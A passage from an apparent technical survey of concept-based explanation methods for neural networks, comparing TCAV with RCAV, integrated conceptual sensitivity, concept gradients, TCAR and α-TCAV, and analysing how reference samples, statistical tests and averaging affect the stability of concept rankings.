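*Best of both worlds* demonstrates the consequence with a small network trained to tell vertical from horizontal bars. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was useless for the task. The network classified every test image correctly, but colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of its three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect the size of sensitivities. When the researchers recomputed the CAVs from resampled examples, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 and seldom came near the neutral 0.5.

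### Taking a finite step

Pfau and colleagues proposed to take an actual step along the CAV and run the rest of the network. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), gives a photo the score

*s* = *p*(*a* + α*v*) − *p*(*a*)

where *p* is the predicted probability of the class and α is the length of the step, usually 10 in their experiments. This takes account of curvature along the way, at the price of a choice of α. If the step is too large, the result may be a set of activations that no real image would produce. They suggest choosing α so that the probability changes by between 0.001 and 0.1. A forward step also doesn't solve saturation, since adding stripes to the very stripy zebra still changes nothing.

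For a whole class, RCAV takes the fraction of photos for which *s* is not negative and subtracts 0.5. Like TCAV, it uses only the sign of *s*, so it would have the same difficulty ranking a weak, consistent concept against a strong one.

To test the scores for individual images, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction changed. RCAV's scores matched the order of these changes for 92 percent of image pairs, compared with 45 percent for TCAV's sensitivities and 50 percent expected from guessing.

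That comparison comes from an early layer, where TCAV did worst. In three later layers, TCAV's sensitivities ordered 68 to 70 percent of the pairs correctly, and RCAV ordered 83 to 91 percent correctly. The finite step may not explain the improvement. RCAV still ordered 81 percent correctly with a step of 0.1, and between steps of 0.1 and 10 the average change in probability was almost exactly proportional to the step, so there can't have been much curvature on average. The choice of output may matter more. RCAV measures a change in the prediction, as the ground truth does, whereas Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's measure as a cosine similarity, which ignores how steep the gradient is.

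Neither method did well on a second dataset, which showed clothes covered in artificial textures. RCAV ordered 64 percent of pairs correctly and TCAV 53 percent. Pfau and colleagues found that adding a texture moved the activations in different directions for different images, so no single CAV could represent it well. Both tests ranked images by their sensitivity to one concept, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee that a method will rank several concepts correctly.

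### Adding up slopes along a path

Handling saturation requires comparing the input with one that lacks the concept. Integrated gradients, an older method for measuring the importance of pixels, averages the slope for each pixel along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. For the very stripy zebra, with stripes as the only input and a baseline of 0, the slope is 10 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average is 10/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 10, the whole logit.

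*Best of both worlds* applies this to concepts. With *a*′ as the baseline's activations, it defines the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) as

ICS = [(*a* − *a*′)·*v*] × ∫₀¹ ∇*h*(*a*′ + *t*(*a* − *a*′))·*v* d*t*

where *h* is now the class's predicted probability. The first factor is how far the photo lies from the baseline along the CAV, and the second is the average sensitivity on the way there. A class's score is the average ICS of its photos, so magnitudes count.

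The result depends on the baseline. One option is to move the photo's own activations a distance λ backwards along the CAV, giving *a*′ = *a* − λ*v*. The formula then reduces to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′), the drop in the output when the analyst removes that much of the concept. This is a finite step like RCAV's, but in the opposite direction. It can detect saturation only if λ is large enough. For the stripy zebra, removing 3 units of stripes lowers the logit by 10, but removing 1 unit doesn't change it.

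Reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors, so ICS stays the same. A high ICS for "dotted" could mean that the photo has more dots than the baseline and dots raise the output, or that it has fewer dots and dots lower it. An analyst can tell which by looking at the two factors separately.

In the experiment with coloured bars, ICS was close to 0 for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on which way the bar lay. The researchers also tested the class "basketball" in a standard image network. Ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had a TCAV score of 1, so TCAV could not rank them. Perceived gender and race scored 0.85 and 0.91. Average ICS ranked ball first and hoop second, followed by floor and jersey. Its values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

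ICS depends on the quality of the CAV. When the researchers reduced the number of concept images from 30 per activation to one for every ten activations, the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts in the bars experiment shrank from 45 to 15 percentage points. Even the lower ratio would require 10,000 images for a layer with 100,000 activations, far more than most analysts use. In large networks, adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images helped in most layers.

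Visual-TCAV also uses integrated gradients, but combines them with the CAV differently. It computes how much each activation contributes to the class's logit, starting from a baseline of zeros. It keeps only the positive contributions, so it can't show that a concept lowers the class's logit. It then weights the contributions by how strongly the concept activates each channel and how clearly the concept appears at each position, and adds them up. In the experiment with misleading tags, these scores followed the networks' accuracy much more closely than the TCAV scores did. One network had learned to recognise zebras by the absence of the other two tags, and the method correctly gave the "Z" tag a score near zero.

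De Santis and colleagues average the scores over 200 images per class. For a concept that appears in only some of the images, such as pews in churches, they use only the images that contain it. Their ranking therefore reflects how much a concept matters when it is present, so a rare concept can come first.

Ordinary integrated gradients divides the change in output exactly among the inputs, but neither concept version keeps this property. Two similar CAVs, such as striped and banded, can both get credit for the same part of the output, so it would be wrong to add their scores or to say that stripes account for a certain percentage of the zebra logit.

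*Best of both worlds* also tests whether ICS helps people. In its study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images as a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69 percent of the time, those who saw only the scores for the whole class 65 percent, and those who also saw the scores for each image 82 percent. The task may have been unfair to class-level scores because it was about individual images, many of them unusual, but the results suggest that a class ranking is a poor guide to single predictions.

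*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides further evidence against ranking by TCAV score. The researchers took concepts found automatically in the activations, removed or restored them in order of importance, and measured how fast the logit changed. One ranking used the Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept. The logit changed faster with this ranking than with the ranking by TCAV score.

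### Concepts without a single direction

All of these scores assume that a concept has the same direction for every photo. Bai and colleagues drop this assumption by training a second model, *g*, to predict the concept from the activations. They usually make it by further training a copy of the network. The concept gradient for a photo is

CG = ∇*g*(*a*)·∇*h*(*a*) / |∇*g*(*a*)|²

The gradient of *g* points in the direction that increases the predicted concept fastest, which can differ from photo to photo. Dividing by the gradient's squared length gives the change in the logit when the predicted concept rises by one unit along the shortest route. In the example with the badly scaled layer, this gives the correct values, 0.1 and 1. If *g* is linear, CG has the same sign as TCAV's sensitivity along the weights of *g*.

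That also means CG can inherit the classifier's errors. In the earlier two-neuron example, the optimal classifier's noise-cancelling weight made the sensitivity −0.3 when it should have been positive. CG would be −0.3/1.64, or about −0.18. A more flexible concept model is still trained to predict the concept as accurately as possible, so training still favors using noise-cancelling activations.

Bai and colleagues first tested CG on a small network whose output was a weighted sum of two sine-wave concepts, so they knew the correct importance of each. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and 0.035 for the best CAV. They then ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour, for photographs of 200 bird species. CG's top 30 attributes included about 98 percent of those that people had marked as present, compared with 61 to 73 percent for TCAV, depending on the network.

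The sine-wave result is better evidence than the bird result. In the bird experiment, the "correct" attributes are the ones the birds have, but a network may recognise a species without using all of them. A method could therefore score well by detecting which attributes are present, whether or not the network relies on them.

CG can also handle all concepts at once, measuring how the output changes when one concept changes and the others stay fixed. Bai and colleagues give the example of an output *x*₀ + *x*₁ with two overlapping concepts, *c*₀ = *x*₀ and *c*₁ = *x*₀ + 0.1*x*₁. The concept gradients are 1 and about 1.09 when computed separately, but −9 and 10 when computed jointly, because raising *c*₀ without changing *c*₁ requires a large drop in *x*₁. Both results are mathematically correct, but Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version because the joint one found only 31 percent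 of the marked attributes in the bird experiment.

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) represent a concept by a region of activation space instead of a direction. They imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its activations may form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any two species, but none can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones, even though they are in different clusters. A region can represent stripes in this case because it can consist of several clusters.

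The method finds the region using a function κ that is large for two nearby sets of activations and small for distant ones. The concept's density at a point is the average κ between that point and the concept examples, minus the average κ between that point and the reference examples. The region is roughly where the density is positive, although in practice the method uses a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which is faster to evaluate. The TCAR score is the fraction of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

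Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR scores with the fraction of each class's examples that show the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeat recordings and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV, and they count TCAV's link between yellow wings and American crows as an error.

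TCAR doesn't use the model's output, so it would give the same score to two networks with identical activations at the chosen layer, even if the later layers of one didn't use the concept. It measures how often a class's images contain the concept in a form that the layer encodes, not how important the concept is to the output. Conversely, a TCAV score can be high for a concept that never appears in a class's images, if moving the activations in the concept's direction would raise the class's logit. This isn't necessarily an error.

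The same limitation affects their medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. They recognised the five official cancer grades from its activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, although the grade was not an input. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were inputs, so the activations could contain the grade even if the prediction did not depend on it.

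## Why scores change when the analysis is repeated

Every score that uses a CAV depends on the reference examples used to compute the CAV. If an analyst keeps the same 50 striped photos but draws new random photos, the CAV changes a little, and so does each zebra photo's sensitivity. Some sensitivities change sign, which changes the TCAV score and sometimes the concept's rank. Using more reference examples makes the CAV and the sensitivities steadier, but it doesn't always make the score steadier.

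### From random photos to a sensitivity

The difference of means is the easiest case to follow. The CAV is *m*₊ − *m*₋, so before scaling, a zebra photo's sensitivity is

*S* = ∇*h*·*m*₊ − ∇*h*·*m*₋

The first term stays the same as long as the analyst keeps the same striped photos. The second is the average of *N* numbers, one for each reference photo. If these numbers are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*N* and standard deviation σ/√*N*. Using ten times as many reference photos therefore cuts the standard deviation only to about a third. With σ = 0.4, the standard deviation of *S* is 0.04 for 100 reference photos and 0.02 for 400.

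This 1/*N* law covers only the variation from the reference photos. Collecting *n* new striped photos for every run as well would add a variance of σ²/*n*, assuming the same spread in both groups. With *n* = 50, raising *N* from 50 to infinity would then only halve the total variance. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed because they are harder to obtain. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 images. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images and found that larger sets also made the CAVs and sensitivities steadier.

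### When the law holds

For the difference of means, the law holds exactly for every *N*, provided that the analyst draws the reference examples independently and their activations have a finite variance. Logistic regression has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore study what happens when *N* grows without limit while the number of concept images stays fixed. They prove that

√*N* (*v*ₙ − *v*∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ

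where *v*ₙ is the CAV from *N* reference examples and *v*∞ is the vector it approaches. For large *N*, the covariance of the CAV is therefore about Σ/*N*.

The proof needs four assumptions. The reference activations must surround the average concept activation, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction. The classifier's constant term must fall at a rate that offsets the growing surplus of reference examples. The CAV must approach a fixed vector. Extreme activations must be rare enough, which is true if the activations have an upper limit. Getting from the normal distribution to the variance also requires that rare, extreme CAVs don't dominate the variance.

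The third assumption is the most important. Because of it, the theorem establishes how fast the CAV settles, but not that it settles. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions on their data and consider them mild. They also derive a 1/*N* law for SVMs under similar conditions.

The law also applies to conceptual sensitivity, because a photo's gradient doesn't depend on the reference examples. The sensitivity's variance is about ∇*h*ᵀΣ∇*h*/*N*.

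### What the experiments measured

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the law on photographs, census records used to predict income, film reviews, and images paired with text. They varied *N* from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each from its own sample of reference examples, and summed the variances of the CAV's entries across the 50. They repeated this ten times. The samples came from fixed pools, ranging from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts, so the results don't include variation from changing the pool.

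They summarised many of the results with curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the variance that remains however many reference examples are used. The table below gives values calculated from these curves for one layer of ResNet50 (photographs) and one layer of BERT (film reviews). If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/*N*, it would fall by a factor of 30 between *N* = 10 and *N* = 300.

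| Data | Method | Factor by which CAV variance falls | Standard deviation of TCAV score, *N* = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Difference of means | 21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Photographs | Logistic regression | 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | SVM | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Film reviews | Difference of means | 30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews | Logistic regression | 5 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

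Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that CAV variance falls approximately as 1/*N* for every method and every kind of data. The fitted curves support this well for the difference of means, less well for logistic regression and poorly for the SVM. One possible reason for the weaker fits is that the theorems for the two classifiers apply to very large *N*, and 300 may not be large enough. Randomness in the SVM's training may also contribute.

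In the census experiments, the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty on large weights all affected how much the CAVs varied, though the CAVs still became steadier as *N* grew. An analyst therefore can't copy a value of *N* from another network and expect the same stability.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew, even though the CAV became steadier. In other settings, the variance fell at first and then levelled off. For film reviews and logistic regression, the score's standard deviation was still 0.15 with 300 reference examples, so an ordinary run could move a score from 0.5 to 0.65.

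### Borderline inputs

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. A small change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, and TCAV then counts the input as 1 instead of 0, or 0 instead of 1.

An input whose true sensitivity is exactly zero behaves differently from one whose true sensitivity is merely small. (The true sensitivity here is the one that infinitely many reference examples would give.) Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity as normally distributed around the true value μ, with variance σ²/*N*. The probability that it comes out positive is then

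*p* = Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The variance of the vote is *p*(1 − *p*). The next table applies the formula to three photos, with σ = 0.4 as before.

| Reference photos | True sensitivity 0.04 | True sensitivity 0.004 | True sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% positive | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% | 50% |
| 300 | 96% | 57% | 50% |
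| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

When the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimates approach zero but remain equally likely to fall on either side, so the variance of the vote stays at 1/4, its highest possible value. When the true sensitivity is 0.004, the sign eventually settles, but getting it right 95 percent of the time takes about 27,000 reference photos. The two cases look almost identical at *N* = 300, so an experiment that stops there can't show whether the variance will stay at 1/4 or fall very slowly.

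Probably few photos have a sensitivity that is exactly zero along *v*∞ but keeps changing sign from one CAV to the next. The gradient of such a photo would have to be exactly perpendicular to *v*∞, which would be a coincidence in most networks. A photo with a gradient of zero, such as the very stripy zebra with the saturated logit, doesn't flip, because its sensitivity is zero along every CAV and TCAV never counts it as positive.

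An experiment by Schnoor and colleagues on bird photographs is consistent with this. They computed difference-of-means CAVs for ten attributes and ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 examples and drawing a new sample 250 times in each setting. The variance of the CAVs fell approximately as 1/*N*. The variance of the TCAV scores fell more slowly, but it was still falling between 160 and 400 examples.

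### Why the votes don't cancel out

One might expect the errors of many borderline photos to average out. The variance of a score based on *m* photos is

Var = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(voteᵢ, voteⱼ)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 zebra photos are borderline. If their votes flipped independently, the score's standard deviation would be only 0.007. But every photo in a run shares the same CAV, so an error that flips one vote tends to flip the votes of other photos with similar gradients. If all 200 flip together, the standard deviation is 0.1, and adding more zebra photos of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

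In the most extreme case, all the later layers are linear, so every photo has the same sensitivity. If that sensitivity is close to zero, the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run.

The formula also gives a rough check on the borderline explanation. If a share *q* of the inputs is borderline and the other votes no longer vary, the variance of the score can't exceed *q*²/4, so a plateau at height *b* requires *q* to be at least 2√*b*. For logistic regression, the fitted plateaus in Wenkmann and Garreau imply that at least 7 percent of the inputs are borderline in the photograph example and at least 30 percent in the film-review example.

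For SVMs on the census data, the plateau would require 46 to 63 percent of a class to have almost no sensitivity to the concept, which seems unlikely. A better explanation for these cases is that the SVM directions never settled, since the fitted curves for their variance also level off far above zero. In one of the same layers, the difference of means gave a plateau of only 0.0003, which requires at least 3.5 percent of the class to have almost no sensitivity. Some of the plateau may therefore come from the method used to find the CAV rather than from the TCAV score.

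### How two concepts swap places

Suppose 60 percent of zebra photos always have a positive sensitivity to "striped" and 20 percent always have a negative one. The remaining 20 percent have a true sensitivity of exactly zero, and in each run their measured sensitivities are either all positive or all negative, with equal probability. Striped therefore scores either 0.8 or 0.6. If "zigzagged" scores 0.75 in every run, striped outranks it in half of them, no matter how many reference photos each run uses.

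The average score for striped over many runs is 0.7, which is below zigzagged's score. A perfect CAV would give striped 0.6, because a sensitivity of zero doesn't count as positive. Zigzagged ranks first in both cases, but an analyst who ran the analysis once would have a 50 percent chance of ranking striped above zigzagged.

Suppose the 20 percent have a true sensitivity of 0.004 instead, with the same σ of 0.4. A perfect CAV would then give striped a score of 0.8, so striped should rank first. It does so in only 57 percent of runs with 300 reference photos, and in 84 percent with 10,000. More reference photos do help in this case, but few analysts would use that many.

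Concepts can also swap places when their scores are further apart. With the standard deviation of 0.15 from the film reviews, two concepts whose average scores differ by 0.2 appear in the wrong order in about 17 percent of runs, assuming their errors are independent and normally distributed.

When the analyst uses the same reference photos for both concepts, the errors are not independent, which can make the concepts easier to compare. If each CAV is computed as a difference of means, the unscaled sensitivity to striped minus that to zigzagged is ∇*h*·(*m*_striped − *m*_zigzagged). The reference average cancels, so new reference photos leave the difference unchanged. Scaling the CAVs to equal length brings some of the variation back. TCAV scores benefit less, because the sign of each sensitivity still depends on the reference photos.

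### Testing a score against 0.5

The safeguard that removed "dotted" from the zebra results of Kim and colleagues is a two-sided t-test on the scores from all the runs, typically 500. It checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 in either direction:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s*/√*R*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *R* is the number of runs. A large positive or negative *t* would be unlikely if the true average were 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to allow for the greater risk of a false alarm. They divide by two, which turns the usual threshold of 0.05 into 0.025. That is lenient for a larger analysis. Testing three textures at nine layers involves 27 tests, so a full correction would lower the threshold to about 0.002.

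Whether a concept's score is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of runs. A usage example in Kim and colleagues' published software sets the number of random experiments to 2. With only two scores, say 0.8 and 0.9, a t-test against 0.5 gives a *p*-value of 0.09, which isn't significant even though both scores are high. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.511 is significant, because the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. With enough runs, any deviation from 0.5 becomes significant, however unimportant the concept is.

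A more basic problem is that the concept images stay the same in all 500 runs. Suppose the "concept" is a random set of 50 photos. With the difference of means, *m*₊ is their average, which differs by chance from the average of all photos. Each run subtracts a new reference average from the same *m*₊, so the CAVs share an accidental direction. Their TCAV scores may be consistently high or low, and the t-test will then give a significant result for a meaningless concept.

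### Testing against shuffled labels

In RCAV, Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the labels that mark which examples show the concept, trains a CAV on the shuffled data, and uses it to compute the class score. They repeated this 500 times in their experiments to see what scores meaningless CAVs produce for a given class and layer. The *p*-value is the fraction of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. They also apply a Bonferroni correction and, to save time, stop shuffling once the result can no longer be significant.

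The false-alarm comparison paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them: textures with great white sharks, and colours with aprons. The t-test on TCAV's scores found a significant effect in every case. Before the correction, RCAV's test found significant effects in 13 percent of the shark cases and 5 percent of the apron cases. After the correction, it found none.

RCAV differs from TCAV in both its score and its test, so Pfau and colleagues also tried different combinations on the shark class. These are the rates of false alarms before correction:

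| Test | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |

The choice of test made the larger difference. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of meaningless CAVs are not normally distributed, and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. Comparing with random directions is also too lenient, probably because patterns in the activations still influence a classifier trained on shuffled labels but have no effect on a random direction.

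These rates come from few tests, and the ground truth is uncertain. Three textures at five layers make 15 tests, so 13 percent would be two false alarms. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. If it uses the texture of water, for instance, some of the false alarms are correct detections.

A stricter test can also miss real effects. If the rest of the network is linear, the real CAV and the shuffled ones all score as far from neutral as possible, so the *p*-value is 1 however strongly the output depends on the concept. The permutation test is therefore least useful in layers close to the output.

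### Significant concepts in an uncertain order

Both tests compare a concept with a neutral value or with meaningless CAVs, not with another concept. In the earlier example, striped has an average score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 runs its *t* is about 45, so it passes the t-test easily, as does zigzagged, which has a steady score of 0.75. But which of the two ranks higher in any single run still depends on chance.

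Sorting the concepts by *p*-value doesn't solve the problem, because a small *p*-value can come from a steady score as well as from a high one. A concept with an average score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would have a *t* of about 112 and would rank ahead of striped. To support ranking one concept above another, an analyst has to test the difference between their scores.

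## Averaging runs and replacing yes-or-no votes

An analyst can make a ranking more stable by repeating the analysis with new reference photos and averaging the scores. When photos are limited, this also pulls the scores towards 0.5, sometimes far enough to make the wrong order more likely. Other methods use all the photos in one run and change how they calculate each zebra photo's vote.

### Averaging several runs

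Kim and colleagues recommended running TCAV several times, and Wenkmann and Garreau set out the procedure, called multi-run TCAV, in these steps:

1. Divide the reference photos at random into *s* sets of equal size, with no photo in more than one set.
2. Compute one CAV from each set, using the same concept images every time.
3. Compute a TCAV score with each CAV, using the same zebra photos every time.
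4. Average the *s* scores.

If the scores are independent and each has variance *V*, the average of *s* scores has variance *V*/*s*. Averaging therefore reduces the variance even when borderline inputs keep *V* from shrinking as the sets grow. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs and found that the average score varied less when they used more runs.

In the earlier example, striped scored 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability because 20 percent of the zebra photos were exactly neutral. Zigzagged always scored 0.75, so a single run wrongly ranked striped first half the time. Over 25 independent runs, striped's average exceeds 0.75 only if it scores 0.8 in at least 19 of them, which has a probability of about 0.7 percent.

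### What splitting the photos costs

Each of those 25 runs needs its own reference photos. If the analyst splits *N* of them evenly among *s* runs, each run gets only *n* = *N*/*s*, so every CAV is noisier. In Schnoor and colleagues' model, a photo with true sensitivity μ then counts as a yes vote with probability Φ(√*n* μ/σ) instead of Φ(√*N* μ/σ).

If a photo has a true sensitivity of 0.04 and σ is 0.4 as before, one run with 100 reference photos gives a yes vote 84 percent of the time. Ten runs with 10 reference photos each give an expected average vote of 0.62, while a perfect CAV would give 1. Adding more runs of 10 brings the average closer to 0.62, not to 1. The average votes for photos with negative sensitivities rise towards 0.5 in the same way, so the two errors can partly cancel in the score for a whole class.

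When they don't cancel, the order can change. In the second version of the example, the borderline photos had a true sensitivity of 0.004, so striped's correct score was 0.8, which ranks it first. A single run with 300 reference photos ranks it first 57 percent of the time. But its expected score in such a run is only 0.71, below zigzagged's 0.75. The average of many runs approaches that expected score, so averaging 25 runs ranks striped first only 4 percent of the time. A single CAV computed from all 7,500 photos would rank it first 81 percent of the time.

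Splitting doesn't always reduce the variance either. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the 1/*s* rule leaves out the extra noise in each smaller run. According to their formulas, dividing the photos among five runs reduces the variance of a photo's vote only if the photo's true sensitivity is less than about 1.8 times the standard error that a single run would have. If the sensitivity is twice that standard error, splitting raises the variance of the vote from 0.022 to 0.030.

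### Ignoring small sensitivities

Martin proposed a threshold as part of a modified procedure that he called Robust TCAV. At the last layer he studied in Inception-v3, he replaced the zebra photos with images of pure noise, and the TCAV score for striped stayed the same. The sensitivities themselves had changed a great deal. He therefore counted only sensitivities above a threshold λ:

TCAV_λ = (number of the class's photos with *S* > λ) / (number of the class's photos)

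In this example, λ = 0.05 removed nearly all the votes from the noise images and kept those from the zebras. To choose λ more systematically, Martin trained 20 meaningless CAVs, each separating one set of random photos from another. He computed the sensitivity of 150 zebra photos to each CAV and set λ to the mean of the 3,000 values plus two standard deviations.

If those values are normally distributed, only about 2 percent of them exceed λ, so a meaningless concept scores close to 0 instead of 0.5. Martin suggests that a score of 0.3 would then be significant. However, a concept that lowers the logit also scores near 0, so the score no longer distinguishes a negative influence from no influence. The vote is also still yes or no, so it can now flip for photos with sensitivities near λ, as it did before for photos near zero.

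Both effects appear in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), by de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues. They trained networks to predict from drone images where two insect groups, stoneflies and caddisflies, are present. They then scored 15 landscape concepts, such as woodland and roads, averaging over 500 runs that each used 500 random image patches.

In the adapted ResNet50, eight of the 15 concepts had the same average score for the presence of caddisflies, 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.00. These scores were stable but couldn't be used to rank the eight concepts. A threshold of 0.05 broke the tie. Woodland stayed at 0.65 while roads fell to 0.02, presumably because roads had a consistent but very weak effect. But the score for buildings fell to 0.28 and its standard deviation rose to 0.32, which suggests that many of the sensitivities for buildings are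 close to 0.05. For temporary grassland and stoneflies, the threshold instead cut the standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.01.

De la Brosse and colleagues decided not to use the threshold. They called a result ambiguous if a concept's scores for the presence and the absence of an insect were both above or both below 0.5. Of 75 results, 27 were ambiguous with the threshold and 12 without it.

This test is biased against using a threshold, because a threshold lowers every score and 0.5 is no longer neutral. In the small vision transformer, for example, wetland scored 0.85 for the presence of stoneflies and 0.29 for their absence. With the threshold, it scored 0.45 and 0.08. The test counts wetland as ambiguous because both scores are below 0.5, although wetland still clearly favours presence.

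A threshold of 0.05 can also mean different things in different studies. De la Brosse and colleagues scaled each gradient to length 1, which turns a sensitivity into a cosine similarity. Without that step, 0.05 could be negligible in one layer and very large in another. An analyst who wants a threshold should compute it for each layer, as Martin did using meaningless CAVs.

### Soft votes

In their preprint of May 2026, Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1, a soft vote. Their method, α-TCAV, computes one CAV from all the examples. It then divides each photo's sensitivity *S*ᵢ by its own standard error τᵢ and passes the result through the normal distribution function Φ. The score for a class with *m* photos is

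α-TCAV score = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Φ(κ *S*ᵢ/τᵢ)

where κ controls how sharply the vote moves from 0 to 1. A very large κ gives back the ordinary TCAV score, and κ = 0 gives every photo a vote of one half.

The standard error measures how much *S*ᵢ would vary if the analyst drew new examples. For the difference of means, there is no need to build the CAV's enormous covariance matrix. The unscaled sensitivity is a difference between two averages, with one number per example image (the photo's gradient times that image's activations), so

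τᵢ² = (variance over concept images)/*n*₊ + (variance over reference images)/*n*₋

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of images in the two groups. This is the usual standard error of a difference between two averages.

The next table shows four invented photos, each with a standard error of 0.04.

| Sensitivity | Sensitivity / standard error | Yes-or-no vote | Soft vote, κ = 1/2 | Soft vote, κ = 1 |
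|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 1 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| −0.04 | −1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Class score | | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

If new examples changed the third photo's sensitivity from 0.004 to −0.004, its yes-or-no vote would drop from 1 to 0, lowering the class score from 0.75 to 0.5. With κ = 1, its soft vote would drop only from 0.54 to 0.46.

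### Two ways to set the sharpness

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. The first is

κ = 1/√(*s* − 1)

which gives the same expected score as multi-run TCAV with *s* runs. To see why, suppose the analyst divides all the examples into *s* equal batches and computes a CAV from each. A batch's sensitivity has variance *s*τ². Once we know the sensitivity *S* from all the examples together, the batch sensitivities vary around *S* with variance (*s* − 1)τ², so each is positive with probability Φ(*S*/(√(*s* − 1) τ)). That is exactly the soft vote.

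The soft vote is therefore the average result of multi-run TCAV over all the ways the examples could be divided into batches. Averaging removes the randomness of the division, so the soft vote's variance can't be larger than that of multi-run TCAV. Schnoor and colleagues prove this for the score of a whole class too, even though all its photos share one CAV. The proof assumes that the CAVs are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

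The second value is κ = 1, which makes the soft vote the posterior probability that the photo's true sensitivity is positive. Computing a posterior means starting with a prior, an assumption about which sensitivities are plausible, and updating it with the examples. The prior here is flat, meaning that it treats all values as equally plausible. This makes the vote too confident if most true sensitivities are close to zero.

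The next table compares the four methods for *s* = 5, which gives κ = 1/2 in the mean-matching setting. All use the same total number of examples. A neutral photo is one with a true sensitivity of exactly zero.

| Method | Variance of a neutral photo's vote | Average vote when the true sensitivity is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Multi-run, five CAVs | 0.05 | 0.81 |
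| Soft vote, mean-matching | 0.032 | 0.81 |
| Soft vote, posterior | 0.083 | 0.92 |

The soft-vote variances come from arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ = κ²/(1 + κ²). The value of ρ is 1/5 for the mean-matching setting and 1/2 for the posterior setting. The mean-matching vote has about a third less variance than multi-run TCAV and is biased towards 0.5 by the same amount. The posterior vote varies more than the multi-run average but is closer to the right answer for photos where the model's output does respond to the concept.

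Schnoor and colleagues present soft votes as a fix for votes that stay unstable however many examples the analyst collects, but their two settings only partly solve the problem. For a neutral photo, more examples shrink *S* and τ together, so *S*/τ varies just as much as before, and the variance in the table stays at 0.032 or 0.083 for any number of examples. Replacing κ/τ with a fixed multiplier would make the vote of a neutral photo settle at one half, but the analyst would have to choose the multiplier for each network and layer.

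Dividing by the standard error also means the vote measures how certain the sign is, and only indirectly how large the effect is. If one photo's gradient is 100 times as steep as another's but points in the same direction, both get the same vote. With enough examples, the vote is almost 0 or 1 for every photo whose true sensitivity isn't zero. So a concept with tiny, consistent effects can still outrank one with large effects on fewer photos, as striped outranked dotted in the earlier example with five zebras.

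A photo with a gradient of zero gets a soft vote of one half, so for a class of only very stripy zebras with saturated logits, stripes would score 0.5 instead of 0. That is less misleading, but the score still doesn't show that the model's output depends on stripes.

### The test on bird photographs

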